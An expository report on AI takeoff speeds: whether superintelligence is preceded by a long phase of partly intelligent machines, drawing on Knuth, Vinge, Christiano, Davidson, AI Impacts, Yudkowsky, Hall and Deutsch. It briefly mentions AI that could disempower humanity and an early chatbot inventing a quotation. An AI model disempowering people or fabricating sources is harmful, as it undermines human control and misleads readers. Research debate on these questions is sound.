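# Gradual or sudden: would superintelligence be preceded by a long period of partly intelligent machines?

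## Knuth's remark of 2023 and the question it raises

A technological singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than humans begin to drive change that people can no longer foresee. Most writers who expect one think it will arrive with superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They disagree about what comes before. Some think the world will first have a long period of weaker, partly intelligent machines that are cheap and available to everyone. Others think a machine either has general intelligence or lacks it, in which case there may be little or no such period. The dispute is older than today's AI systems, but this section begins with a letter that Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, sent to a colleague in April 2023.

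### Twenty questions for ChatGPT

The colleague was Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the mathematics program Mathematica, and the subject was ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Knuth thought up twenty questions for it and asked a graduate student to type them in. Knuth (2023) dates the experiment to 7 April and prints the questions and answers verbatim, followed by his own comments. He wanted to see what form the answers would take and had no use for the information itself. He chose most of the questions to test largely unrelated skills.

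The writing impressed Knuth, who called it "way better than 99% of copy that people actually write". The model replied sensibly to "Why did you say that?", a question that makes sense only to someone who has followed the conversation. When asked for a sentence made only of five-letter words, it produced "Silly jokes told with mirth bring mirthful grins". Only five of the eight words have five letters, but Knuth thought most people would do worse.

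But some of ChatGPT's answers got facts wrong or missed them. Asked how many chapters there are in *The Haj*, a novel by Leon Uris, it answered 51 and an epilogue, and gave the titles of three parts. The book has 77 chapters and no epilogue, and its parts have other titles. Knuth remarked that ChatGPT's answer had read like the best so far. When the question was what Winston Churchill thought of Alan Turing, ChatGPT quoted a 1941 letter that Knuth believes to be a total fabrication. Asked whether the NASDAQ would rise on Saturday, it discussed economic indicators and suggested consulting a financial adviser, but did not mention that the exchange is closed on Saturdays.

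Near the end of the letter, Knuth remarked that novelists had written for decades about life after a singularity. As far as he knew, none of them had realised that the singularity would almost surely be preceded by a world in which "machines are 0 ..." and millions of people can use them freely at essentially no cost. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) had quoted the passage on his blog by 20 May.

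The "(say)" is there for a reason. Knuth measured nothing, and the same letter that puts ChatGPT's intelligence at a ten-thousandth puts its prose above nearly all human copy. One can believe both, since writing well and being intelligent may be different things, but the tiny number clearly depends on what one decides to count. It was also a verdict on one chatbot in one week. In early May Wolfram passed a programming question of Knuth's to GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, and Knuth judged the reply the best possible. (In 2026, after an AI system had solved a problem he was stuck on, Knuth, in *Claude's Cycles*, wrote that he would have to revise his opinions.)

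A more fundamental objection is that generality may be all or nothing. If so, no machine can have 0.01% of it, and the chatbots of 2023 had none, however many people were using them. The long period of partly intelligent machines that Knuth thought almost certain might then never happen.

### Vinge's singularity

Knuth took the word "singularity" from a discussion that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had done most to start. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier in a conversation about accelerating technology, though he seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence. He argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, it will go much faster and will include the creation of still greater minds. At that point, he thought,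 human models of the future stop working. He expected the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023, the year of Knuth's letter, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge listed "symptoms" that people should see before superintelligence arrived. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to an ever smaller elite. Symbolic mathematics programs, the kind of software Wolfram sells, already relieved people of low-level drudgery. So at least one novelist had described a lead-up to superintelligence, though he did so in an essay and did not include chatbots.

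Yet Vinge expected the event itself to be abrupt, perhaps surprising even the researchers who caused it. He imagined one of them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic!" This expectation rested partly on a guess that the software would be tricky and need many false starts. The first self-aware machine would then probably appear only when hardware was already well beyond the power of a brain, so it would have computing power to spare from the start.

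Vinge also doubted that speed alone could turn a lesser mind into a greater one. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would reach a single human insight. The example suggests that general intelligence is a matter of kind. But Vinge thought a mind could surpass ours in kind too, and he called this "strong superhumanity" to distinguish it from a human mind that merely runs faster. Anyone who thinks humans are already fully general would have to reject this second claim.

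### Hard takeoff, soft takeoff, or none

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* to have these ideas examined properly. He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. For two weeks in September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people with high hopes for technology.

In a post dated 16 September, Vinge divided the possibilities into three: the singularity does not happen (or nobody can recognise it), there is a hard takeoff, or there is a soft takeoff (in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). "Takeoff" here means the passage from machines of limited ability to superintelligence. A hard takeoff is abrupt and a soft one is drawn out, though Vinge did not say how many days or years either would take.

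Vinge then ranked the outcomes, though he called it really foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a "very hard takeoff" from computing spread finely across many networked devices. Second was no singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering as they know it and fail to manage the complexity. Intelligence amplification, in which computers make their users cleverer, tied for third with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines grow together into something like a single organism. He expected Metaman to be "very 'gentle'".

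Hanson was not satisfied. As far as he could see, "singularity" now meant only that big changes will come when superhumans do. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but he did not make them part of the concept and would not defend them, and timing was what Hanson wanted to argue about. Hanson read Vinge as saying that progress goes faster when the processors doing the thinking go faster. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that human progress sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. It is also hard to reconcile with the twentieth century, when computers became vastly faster without much change in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, another participant, answered that there might be a threshold, with computers still too weak in total to matter. He could well be right, but nobody could check it in 1998, and an argument should not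 get much credit just for explaining why no effect is visible yet.

### Existence, length and importance

Much of the trouble in these exchanges comes from confusing three questions about the intermediate phase, a period in which machines are partly intelligent, widely used and still well short of human level. The questions are whether such a phase exists, how long it lasts, and how much its machines matter.

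Knuth thought that partly intelligent machines would "almost surely" come before superintelligence. His mention of millions of users suggests that he thought these machines would matter too, at least as a part of daily life. He did not specify how long this period would last, and six months of 0.01% machines would fit his remark as well as sixty years. In 1993, Vinge accepted that there would be a run-up with serious effects on jobs but still predicted that it would end suddenly, so showing that weaker machines came first does not refute him.

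Conversely, even if general intelligence does not come in parts, the machines that precede it could still be important. The steam engine changed a good deal without having any general intelligence.

"Human-level" here means able to do the intellectual work that people do, about as well as they do it, but writers define the term differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects the competing definitions. One requires a machine to do most economically valuable work, another to do most human professions at the level of a typical worker, and a stricter one to match the best experts at virtually every cognitive task. A machine could meet the weaker definitions years before the strictest, so two people could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether the intermediate phase was over.

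### Ability, money and the calendar

Even with definitions settled, whether a change is gradual or sudden depends on what is measured. Suppose a bookkeeper's job consists of 100 tasks, and a program masters ten more of them every year. Its ability rises steadily for ten years. Because somebody still has to do the remaining tasks, the firm's wage bill may hardly change for nine years and then drop in the tenth. Suppose instead that the program masters all 100 tasks overnight, but the law requires a human signature on every account and clients want to keep the person they know. The wage bill then takes fifteen years to come down.

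Gradual gains in ability can also arrive suddenly in time. Suppose the program goes through the same job in six equal stages, each taking half as long as the one before: 32 months, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. It skips no stage, but the first three take 56 months and the last three take 7. The bookkeeper would have a quiet period of more than four and a half years, followed by seven very bad months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI development with a capability index that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for AI that surpasses human scientific ability in all fields. The pace of progress is research productivity, which rises as the AI gets better, multiplied by the computing power used for research raised to an exponent no greater than 1. If the exponent is one half, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace. Even so, the modelled takeoff lasts 18 months, with about 15 spent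 on the first half of the index and about 3 on the second. These numbers depend on chosen assumptions, since nobody has a real takeoff to measure. But the model does show that a smooth rule can produce an ending that feels like a jump.

In 1998 Finney worried about "social shear", in which laboratories produce ideas far faster than society can absorb them. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which they absorbed change had long limited growth. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when people deploy it widely and when society visibly changes, and they blame much confused forecasting on mixing these up. They cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing the wording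 of a question can move such answers by ten to fifteen years, which leaves most of the 69-year gap unexplained. Perhaps many respondents expect adoption to lag ability by two generations, but it seems at least as likely that they never compared their two answers.

The usual terms are also misleading. Many writers use "slow takeoff" to mean a takeoff with a visible run-up. Because that run-up can start early, a "slow" takeoff may reach superintelligence sooner than a "fast" one. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

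### One machine, any program

The all-or-nothing objection draws its force from a property of computers called computational universality. A universal computer can run any program, so with the right program and enough memory and time, it can compute whatever any other computer can. An old laptop and a supercomputer therefore differ in speed and storage but not, in principle, in what they can compute. An adding machine is not universal, because its one job is built into its wheels and no instructions can make it play chess. Alan Turing described a universal machine in 1936, before anyone had built one.

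People on the Extropians list were already applying the idea to minds. In July 1998 a member named Damien complained that believers in superintelligence rely on the universality of computers and then expect the result to do something beyond it. Hanson, in *Re: The Singularity*, directed a puzzled reader to Damien's essay on the subject. The objection to Knuth also relies on universality, but its conclusion is that there is nothing partway up to our level, whereas Damien concluded that there is nothing above it.

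The rest of this report considers three positions. The gradual view, which includes Knuth's remark, is that weaker machines will come before superintelligence and will change the world a great deal before it arrives. The universality view is that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that machines will reach it in one step. The feedback view, which is the closest of the three to Vinge's essay, is that ability may rise smoothly, but change will become sudden once machines improve machines fast enough.

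## The gradual view: weaker machines come first and already matter

### The ladder of animals

Long before chatbots, people who expected machines to match human minds often thought they would match simpler animals first. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, then extended the trend in computing power to predict when machines would match it. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level machines by 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040, with robots reaching the level of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020 and a monkey around 2030. Kurzweil's charts went from insect to mouse to human, and around 2000 he predicted human-level machines in the late 2020s. Both measured the human level mainly by computing power, which leaves open who will write the software and when.

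Kevin Warwick, a professor at the University of Reading, gave a more alarming version of the gradual view in his 1997 book *March of the Machines*. As his former colleague Mark Bishop recounts in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Warwick held that some robots already had the brain power of an insect, that robots with the brain power of a cat would come soon, and that machines as intelligent as people would follow soon after. Bishop did not believe this in 1997 and still did not when he wrote the essay. He borrowed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's objection that a monkey climbing a tree gets a little nearer to the moon but can never reach it that way. An insect-level robot is evidence that a human-level one is coming only if the same kind of progress can lead to both.

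Moravec's first date passed without a human-level machine. Kurzweil's is still open, and looks much less eccentric than it did in 2000. The rungs have held up worse than the dates, because nobody built a machine at the level of a mouse, then a cat, then a person. The chatbot that Knuth questioned in 2023 wrote better than most people but could not have hunted as a cat does. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a long written debate, he said that the language model GPT-3 was less deeply general than a chimpanzee. GPT-3 was also better than any chimpanzee at a wide variety of text problems, so it doesn't fit on any rung.

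The modern gradual view starts with how useful machines are, rather than which animal's intelligence they match. Even if robots had advanced from one animal level to the next, a mouse-level robot might not have been much use.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making advanced AI safe, wrote the best-known version in 2018, in an essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. The argument is short:

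1. Before anyone can build a superintelligence, someone can build a slightly worse version, because worse versions are easier to build.
2. A slightly worse version would have almost as large an effect on the world.
3. So the world will already have changed enormously by the time superintelligence arrives.

If a superintelligence could make the world economy grow by 100% a year, for example, Christiano would expect an earlier AI that was very powerful but not superintelligent to make it grow by perhaps 50%. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years rather than months or decades. This estimate doesn't follow from the two premises, since someone could accept both and still believe that the slightly worse version would arrive only a few days before the superintelligence.

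The second premise also requires people to be working hard at making weak machines useful. Christiano made this point when others noted how small a biological step separates apes from humans. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so an easy and enormous improvement in that ability could go unmade for millions of years. An AI company, by contrast, would make a trivial change if it made its product ten times better.

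Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his pattern. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

### Four years before one

Christiano proposed a criterion to make the disagreement testable. In a slow takeoff, world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before the single year begins, because any one-year doubling also lies inside some four-year period in which output doubles. World output now grows roughly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

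*A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI can substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, from about 1 to 4, 11, 33 and 100. Over those four years the total goes from 101 to 200, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling. In the fifth year AI output rises from 100 to 300 and the total doubles again, so this case meets the criterion for a slow takeoff. But AI output has gone from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years, and most people who lived through that would find it odd to call it slow.

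If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced 12.5, because the total would then go from 112.5 to 225. AI would have added only about an eighth to world output over the previous four years, so the criterion would fail. In this simple model, the threshold between slow and fast is about a tripling of AI output per year.

Other writers define slow and fast takeoff differently. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, quotes definitions from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definitions.

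A "slow" takeoff may reach superintelligence sooner, in part because the weaker machines can help with AI research. Yudkowsky thought it unfair to compare slow and fast takeoffs that end on the same date because, he said, people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later than he does. He is right that the comparison cannot show whether takeoff will be slow or fast, but weaker machines can still speed up research, and one can try to estimate by how much.

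### Davidson's model

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a report in which Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who now does the work.

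The 20% figure is arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% would be too low, since one or two successes such as self-driving vehicles could account for it, and that at 50% the world might already be transformed. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so 20% of that half is about $10 trillion a year.

Davidson estimated how much harder the 100% machine is to build than the 20% machine. He measured difficulty in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm learns as much from half the computation, effective compute doubles. His best guess was that the 100% machine needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% machine, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

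Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for this number is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which gives about five factors of ten. Extrapolating from the weak link between brain size and IQ gives about two. He pointed out that the brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, which is a mistake. An AI may be so much better suited to some tasks than to others that it automates 20% of the economy by methods that wouldn't come close to automating the rest. Machines may already do over 80% of the cognitive tasks that people performed in 1700, when most people farmed, without being close to doing all of them. But the tasks in a job depend on one another, and if automating a fifth of an employee's work is nearly as hard as automating all of it, the gap is small.

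AI crosses the gap through better algorithms, cheaper chips, and more spending on the largest training run. Davidson estimated that human investment alone would produce about half an order of magnitude of progress per year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. He then added the help from AI itself, which takes over more of the research as it improves.

In a simplified version, the gap has four equal steps, each of which would take people two years without AI. Suppose AI can do 20% of the research at the start of the first step, then 40%, 60% and 80% at the start of the next three, and each step's time falls in proportion to the share of the work left for people. The steps then take 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 years, for a total of four years instead of eight. The first half of the gap takes 2.8 of those four years.

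Davidson's full model has many more parts than my simple steps, including delays from tasks that need physical equipment and gains from the faster growth of an economy with more AI in it. With his best guess for every input, takeoff took about five years. When he drew the inputs at random from the ranges he thought plausible, the median takeoff was about three years, and a tenth of the runs took less than ten months.

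Davidson then used his judgement to adjust these results for what the model omits. He gave the following probabilities in the companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, assuming that human-level AI (here, AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff takes less than | Counting tasks in the whole economy | Counting AI research tasks only |
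|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 10% | no figure |
| 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Takeoff is slower when one counts only AI research, even though Davidson expected AI to automate that part of the economy first, because the count starts earlier. Suppose that in the simplified version AI research runs one step ahead of everything else, so that AI can do 40% of the research by the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks. Counted by research, takeoff starts at the beginning and lasts four years. Counted by the whole economy, it starts 1.6 years later, when progress is already faster. The remaining steps take 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 years, and the last takes almost no time because research is by then fully automated, so the total is about two and a half years.

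Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043. An earlier Open Philanthropy model had given 2053, using the same assumptions about how hard the training would be but leaving out the help from weaker AI. Davidson attributed about six of the ten years' difference to that help, which gives a rough idea of how much sooner human-level AI might arrive in a "slow" takeoff.

The model measures ability, and Davidson expected use to lag behind it. He guessed that, if AI systems reliably do what people want, they would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but would take about ten years to go from being used for 20% of tasks to over 95%. He also gave a 15% chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. In that case, weaker machines would have come first without transforming much, and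 Christiano's conclusion would be wrong even though progress was continuous.

All these figures date from January 2023, when Davidson put annual revenue from AI at $10 billion to $100 billion. He expected investors to "wake up" to AI's potential in about 2034, which looks far too late. When another author tried to run the model on newer data in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, forecasts of AI investment for 2025 alone were already in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If human-level AI is easier to train than Davidson assumed, the takeoff would be shorter as well as earlier. When he cut the assumed training requirement by a factor of 100,000, his probability of a takeoff under one year rose from about 25% to about 40%.

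In the later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden start from AI that has fully automated AI research and estimate how much further better software alone would take it. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of it would. This does not replace the three-year estimate, which starts from an earlier point, but it does suggest that the last part of even a gradual takeoff would be fast.

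### How often technologies jump

Christiano treats smooth progress as normal and nuclear weapons as an exception. AI Impacts tried to find out how rare such exceptions are. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

AI Impacts measured a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units are 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group counted 10 to 100 years as moderate and more than 100 as large. It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point plainly departed from it.

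AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses an example from computer chess. In 2007 the ratings of the best programs jumped by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress, which is easy to see on a graph but too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity. The main list of chess-program ratings contained no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018.

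Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT per unit of weight to about twice its power. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 times.

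AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so its 32% figure is at best an upper limit on the share of technologies that jump. According to a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate attempt at a base rate, candidates had passed several rounds of selection before entering the calculation. Even in AI Impacts' hand-picked set, only about 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. AI Impacts concluded that the base rate is very low and that no argument it had seen gave good reason to expect a higher one for AI, though it called the question open.

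I would put less weight on this result than the numbers alone might seem to justify. One reason, which comes from the cases themselves, is that gradual improvements can combine into a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how this happened with the speed of Atlantic crossings. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes kept getting faster and their range slowly grew, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross. The first non-stop flight did so in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

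The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The trend did not continue, and it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. An AI trend that accelerated steeply enough could likewise transform the world in a year without counting as a discontinuity, so a low base rate of discontinuities is weak evidence against the feedback view.

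AI Impacts excluded cases in which a quantity goes from zero to something, because every new invention does that. The universality view predicts this kind of change for general intelligence. The group answers that if such a first step mattered, some broader quantity that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. That is reasonable, but it changes the question from whether the machine is new to whether its first version is good enough to matter.

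### The weaker version that does not matter

Yudkowsky's 2021 response to Christiano's essay concentrates on this point. He accepts that weaker versions come first, and says that an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before a critical one. But he does not accept that a nearly identical design must have nearly the same effect. The Wright brothers built earlier prototypes, he says, but these could not fly even at a fifth of the speed. He also asks which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

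Yudkowsky's second reason for expecting weaker machines to have little effect is that regulation and habit will stop people from using them. A vaccine that takes a day to design still takes many months to approve, so an AI that designs it in an hour changes almost nothing. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the road, but they could not stop a superintelligence that acts without permission. He therefore expects world output to grow at its ordinary pace until the world ends abruptly. In hindsight, people could always call some earlier system a sign of what was coming, and he was willing to count GPT-3 as one, "for all the good it does". On this view, it would make no difference if Knuth were right about millions of people using 0.01% machines.

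Christiano replied that AI becomes useful a little at a time, in one field after another. He expected "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, and much faster programming well before superintelligence. The main question for him was whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it would be a really big deal, and he thought they usually build it somewhat before and then improve it.

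When OpenAI's programming model Codex was new, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what it showed. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, and that the next-best coding assistant had not been useful. Christiano answered that Codex was not useful yet either. Coding assistants later became useful in stages, as he had predicted. But Yudkowsky had already said that a prediction of primitive systems before powerful ones "sounds legit", so this counts less against him than it might seem to.

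Christiano said that big leaps, such as that of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He thought they become much harder in a field where many firms have already spent huge sums. He expected trillions of dollars to go into AI and chip research before the end, but Yudkowsky said this was close to impossible on his own model. Christiano said a rise in research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling to use AI in AI research and then one day changed their minds.

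Christiano did not accept that regulation would block everything else. There are factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors to build, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to allow it. This seems right to me about the world as a whole, and Yudkowsky's argument is weakest here, because it requires almost all the useful applications of weaker AI to run into the same obstacles. But a few successful industries would not meet Christiano's own criterion. Output has to double across the entire world economy, including the parts where permission is slow, before AI gets so good that the question no longer matters.

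The two were fairly close on generality. Christiano thought machines would become universal, meaning roughly that they could work out anything given enough time, while they were still weaker than people and long before they transformed the world. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true". His only objection was that it doesn't guarantee a long wait. Once a weak but general machine exists, someone may give it a hundred times as much computing power, and Christiano's argument doesn't show that the result will take another five years to become dangerous.

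## The universality view: general intelligence is reached in one step

A weak general machine of the kind that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed would be limited in speed, memory or knowledge but still fully general. People who hold the universality view think generality is what matters.

### The argument in steps

Nobody seems to have made this argument as a direct reply to Knuth. The version below combines claims by several writers, most of whom would change at least one line.

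1. Some systems are general: given enough time, they could learn or explain anything that any other mind could. Other systems are not.
2. Generality resembles computational universality in having no fractions. A system has it or lacks it.
3. A system that lacks it has only special-purpose skills, such as playing chess or imitating conversation. These come in degrees, but no amount of them adds up to part of a general mind.
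4. So no machine is 0.01% of a general mind, or 40% of one.
5. So people should not expect a long phase of such machines before the first general one.

Step 4 follows from steps 1 to 3. Step 5 is weaker than it seems, because "such machines" means fractions of a general mind. It is compatible with decades of special-purpose machines that matter in the way the steam engine did, and Knuth could fairly say that this was what he meant. Ruling out such a period also requires the claim that special-purpose machines never matter much.

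A general machine can also be slow. At a ten-thousandth of human speed, it would need about nine years to do the thinking a person does in an eight-hour day, and it would make some sense to call it 0.01% intelligent. If machines like that came first and got faster over decades, the intermediate phase would be long, even though every machine in it was fully general.

### Hall's threshold for learning

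John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether learning has a level analogous to computational universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. He distinguished this from the question of whether people can build a machine as clever as themselves. Even if they can, both they and the machine might be unable to improve beyond some limit.

Hall also distinguished universality from speed. He expected that ten years after the first human-level program, the same program on equally expensive hardware would run 1,000 times as fast. It could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But if the original had a ceiling, the faster copy would have the same one.

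Many AI researchers thought unlimited self-improvement was impossible, and called the belief in it the "bootstrap fallacy". They could point to decades of failed programs. Some programs learned from experience but only within a fixed area, and the more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat, came closest to the kind of learning people wanted, but then stopped making progress. Animals learn too, but there seems to be a limit to what any of them can learn.

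Another objection, this one theoretical, is that no useful learner will be universal. Any learner needs a prior bias towards certain patterns, because more than one pattern always fits the same observations. For example, 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number doubles the last, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two. A strong bias makes learning fast where the bias is right and hopeless where it is wrong, so a learner fast enough to be useful will be narrow.

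Hall answered with analogies. Living cells reproduce themselves, so self-reproduction is possible even though no factory can build a copy of itself. Evolution involves much the same search problem as Lenat's programs, but it did not stop at single-celled life. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of prediction, described an ideal method that finds any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can run it, but Hall saw no barrier to ever better approximations. These points show at most that universality is possible.

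Hall found the scientific community more convincing. A single scientist forgets things, gets set in his ways and dies, but science has repeatedly replaced its basic ideas, including ones that seemed obvious. He answers the objection about bias in the same way. Individuals often have the wrong bias, but a community can try many and eventually find one that fits. If people can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them, so on this argument human-level machines are enough for universality.

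Science would also have had a few centuries of success if it had a ceiling it had not yet reached. A community is an awkward example of something that can't exist in part, since its members can be removed one at a time. Hall himself suspected that the average person might be "just below the level of universality", and that research science takes an IQ of about 140. A person can be just below a threshold only if the underlying quantity varies continuously.

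Hall accepted the threshold but expected a slower takeoff than writers such as Vinge feared. He asked whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. He was wrong about programming, which AI took up early. But a world where AIs work as secretaries and cannot improve themselves would still count as an intermediate phase.

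Hall thought that unlimited feedback would require a community of machines at the level of research scientists. In 2007 he estimated that one ordinary human-level mind would occupy one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers. The first versions of the software would be incomplete and full of bugs. People take years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field, and a scientific community needs longer still to develop a theory.

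Hall's hardware estimate has not held up well, and his figure of a lifetime's work in two weeks suggests that training an expert need not take long either. The need for a community is harder to dismiss. Anyone with enough computers can copy a program, but a thousand copies of one mind may share its blind spots, and Hall's community works because its members have different ones. The existence of the threshold does not determine how soon takeoff follows it, because that depends on how soon somebody can assemble such a group.

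### Deutsch's universal explainer

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped to found quantum computing, argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are already "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. He sees this as one case of a wider pattern, the "jump to universality".

Deutsch also uses writing as an example. A script with one sign for each word needs a new sign for every new word, and scribes can go on improving it this way for centuries. Once signs stand for sounds, a few dozen can spell every word, including words nobody has coined yet. The decisive change may be small, and people may make it for a narrow purpose. Real scripts often mixed the two kinds of sign for a long time, though Deutsch could answer that a mixed script becomes universal once its set of sound signs is complete.

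Deutsch expected AI to arrive the same way, "in a jump to universality, starting from something much less powerful". He wrote that imitating a person comes in degrees, so chatbots might become much better at it without getting any closer to thinking. This argument, made twelve years before Knuth's letter, covers most of steps 2 and 3. But he called the jump a guess, and allowed that there could conceivably be other levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer. He assumed there were none because the relevant abilities seem to have arrived together in humans and he knew of no plausible argument for separating them. If such levels exist, a machine on one of the lower ones would be partly general in a sense he would have to accept.

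Deutsch is more confident that there is no level of intelligence above ours. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if the limit is speed or memory, pencils and computers make up for it. If it is anything else, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural. This second reply overlooks the possibility that an explanation exists which some other kind of mind could grasp and ours could not, which would involve nothing supernatural. People also might not notice that there were thoughts they were unable to have.

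A clerk with a pencil can carry out a computation line by line with no idea what it is about, and Deutsch agrees that being able to compute anything is not enough for general intelligence. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he says that a brain, a chess engine and a language model are all equal as hardware but differ in their programs. General intelligence, he says, is a kind of program that nobody yet understands "even in principle". The jump he has in mind is therefore in software. Theorems about universal machines cannot establish it on their own, because laptops have long been universal machines.

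In a 2012 essay, Deutsch gave a reason why ordinary engineering might never produce general intelligence. Programmers usually know what a correct output looks like, but if they want a program that explains dark matter, they can't list the acceptable explanations without having found the explanation themselves. One reply is that checking an explanation is often easier than finding one, so a program could generate hypotheses and test each against existing data. Generating them at random would take absurdly long, but that is a problem of efficiency, which can improve gradually.

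Deutsch has since held to this view. Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the summary of a talk he gave, states that progress in AI is not progress in AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general property). In the 2025 interview he says that language models have perhaps doubled his writing speed. He hopes they go much further, but he thinks their direction is "almost the opposite" of AGI.

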